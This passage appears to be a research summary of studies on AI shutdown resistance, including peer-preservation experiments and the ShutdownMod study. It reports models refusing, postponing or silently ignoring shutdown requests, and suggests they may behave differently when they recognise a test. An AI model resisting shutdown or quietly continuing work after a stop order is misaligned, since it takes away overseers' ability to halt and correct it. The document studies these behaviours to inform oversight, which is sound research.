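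A separate experiment suggests that information about a peer also changes how a model treats its own shutdown. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* tested four models, some now old, on shutdown decisions with and without such information. With it, the rate of self-preservation rose from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. Responses varied widely between models, and some complied fully.

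*ShutdownMod*, the October 2026 study by Biyani and colleagues, looks at what happens after a shutdown request arrives. It used recordings from two benchmarks and a collection of real developers' sessions. There were six kinds of request, including a direct order to stop and a warning that the agent had used 95% of its budget. A model could openly postpone or refuse the shutdown.

GPT-5.6-Sol and Grok 4.6, later models from two of the developers in the Palisade study, failed to comply in at most 0.4% of trials in any collection. The highest rate in any collection was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks. That model also failed to comply with 18.2% of direct orders to stop in the developers' sessions. The two studies used different tasks and requests, so the low rates do not show that newer models would behave better in the earlier experiment.

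In 70.5% of the non-compliant responses from the developers' sessions, the agent openly postponed or refused the shutdown. In most of those from the two benchmarks, it simply carried on with the task, so an operator who looked only for explicit refusals would have missed them.

Obeying every shutdown request would not be a solution. In a further test without signatures, the researchers hid shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 planted requests. Qwen, which was the least willing to stop for genuine requests on the same benchmark, stopped for none. A model can ignore a planted request and still pass non-refusal, because the request is not a stop signal from the operator. But without some way to check the source, the model cannot tell a planted request from a genuine one.

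The study measures obedience, which is only part of non-refusal. As Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that persuaded its operator never to ask for a shutdown would count as fully compliant. They tested only goals given in the models' instructions, not goals a model might have acquired in training.

The models may also have recognised the test. Two other language models estimated how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. For the developers' sessions, the average estimate rose from 0.43 before the shutdown exchange to 0.79 with it included. For the benchmarks, it was above 0.9 with or without the exchange. If models behave differently when they recognise a test, the measured rates may not apply to real use. Gunter and colleagues expect the same difficulty with embeddings.

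A trial in *ShutdownMod* also ends with the model's answer. The researchers blocked any task commands the models proposed, and the paper states that an output announcing termination does not show that a process has stopped permanently. The experiment therefore does not test permanence or whether the operator could reach the off state by other means. To test permanence, researchers would have to let an agent act, start helpers and schedule work, then shut it down and check later whether anything it had started was still running.
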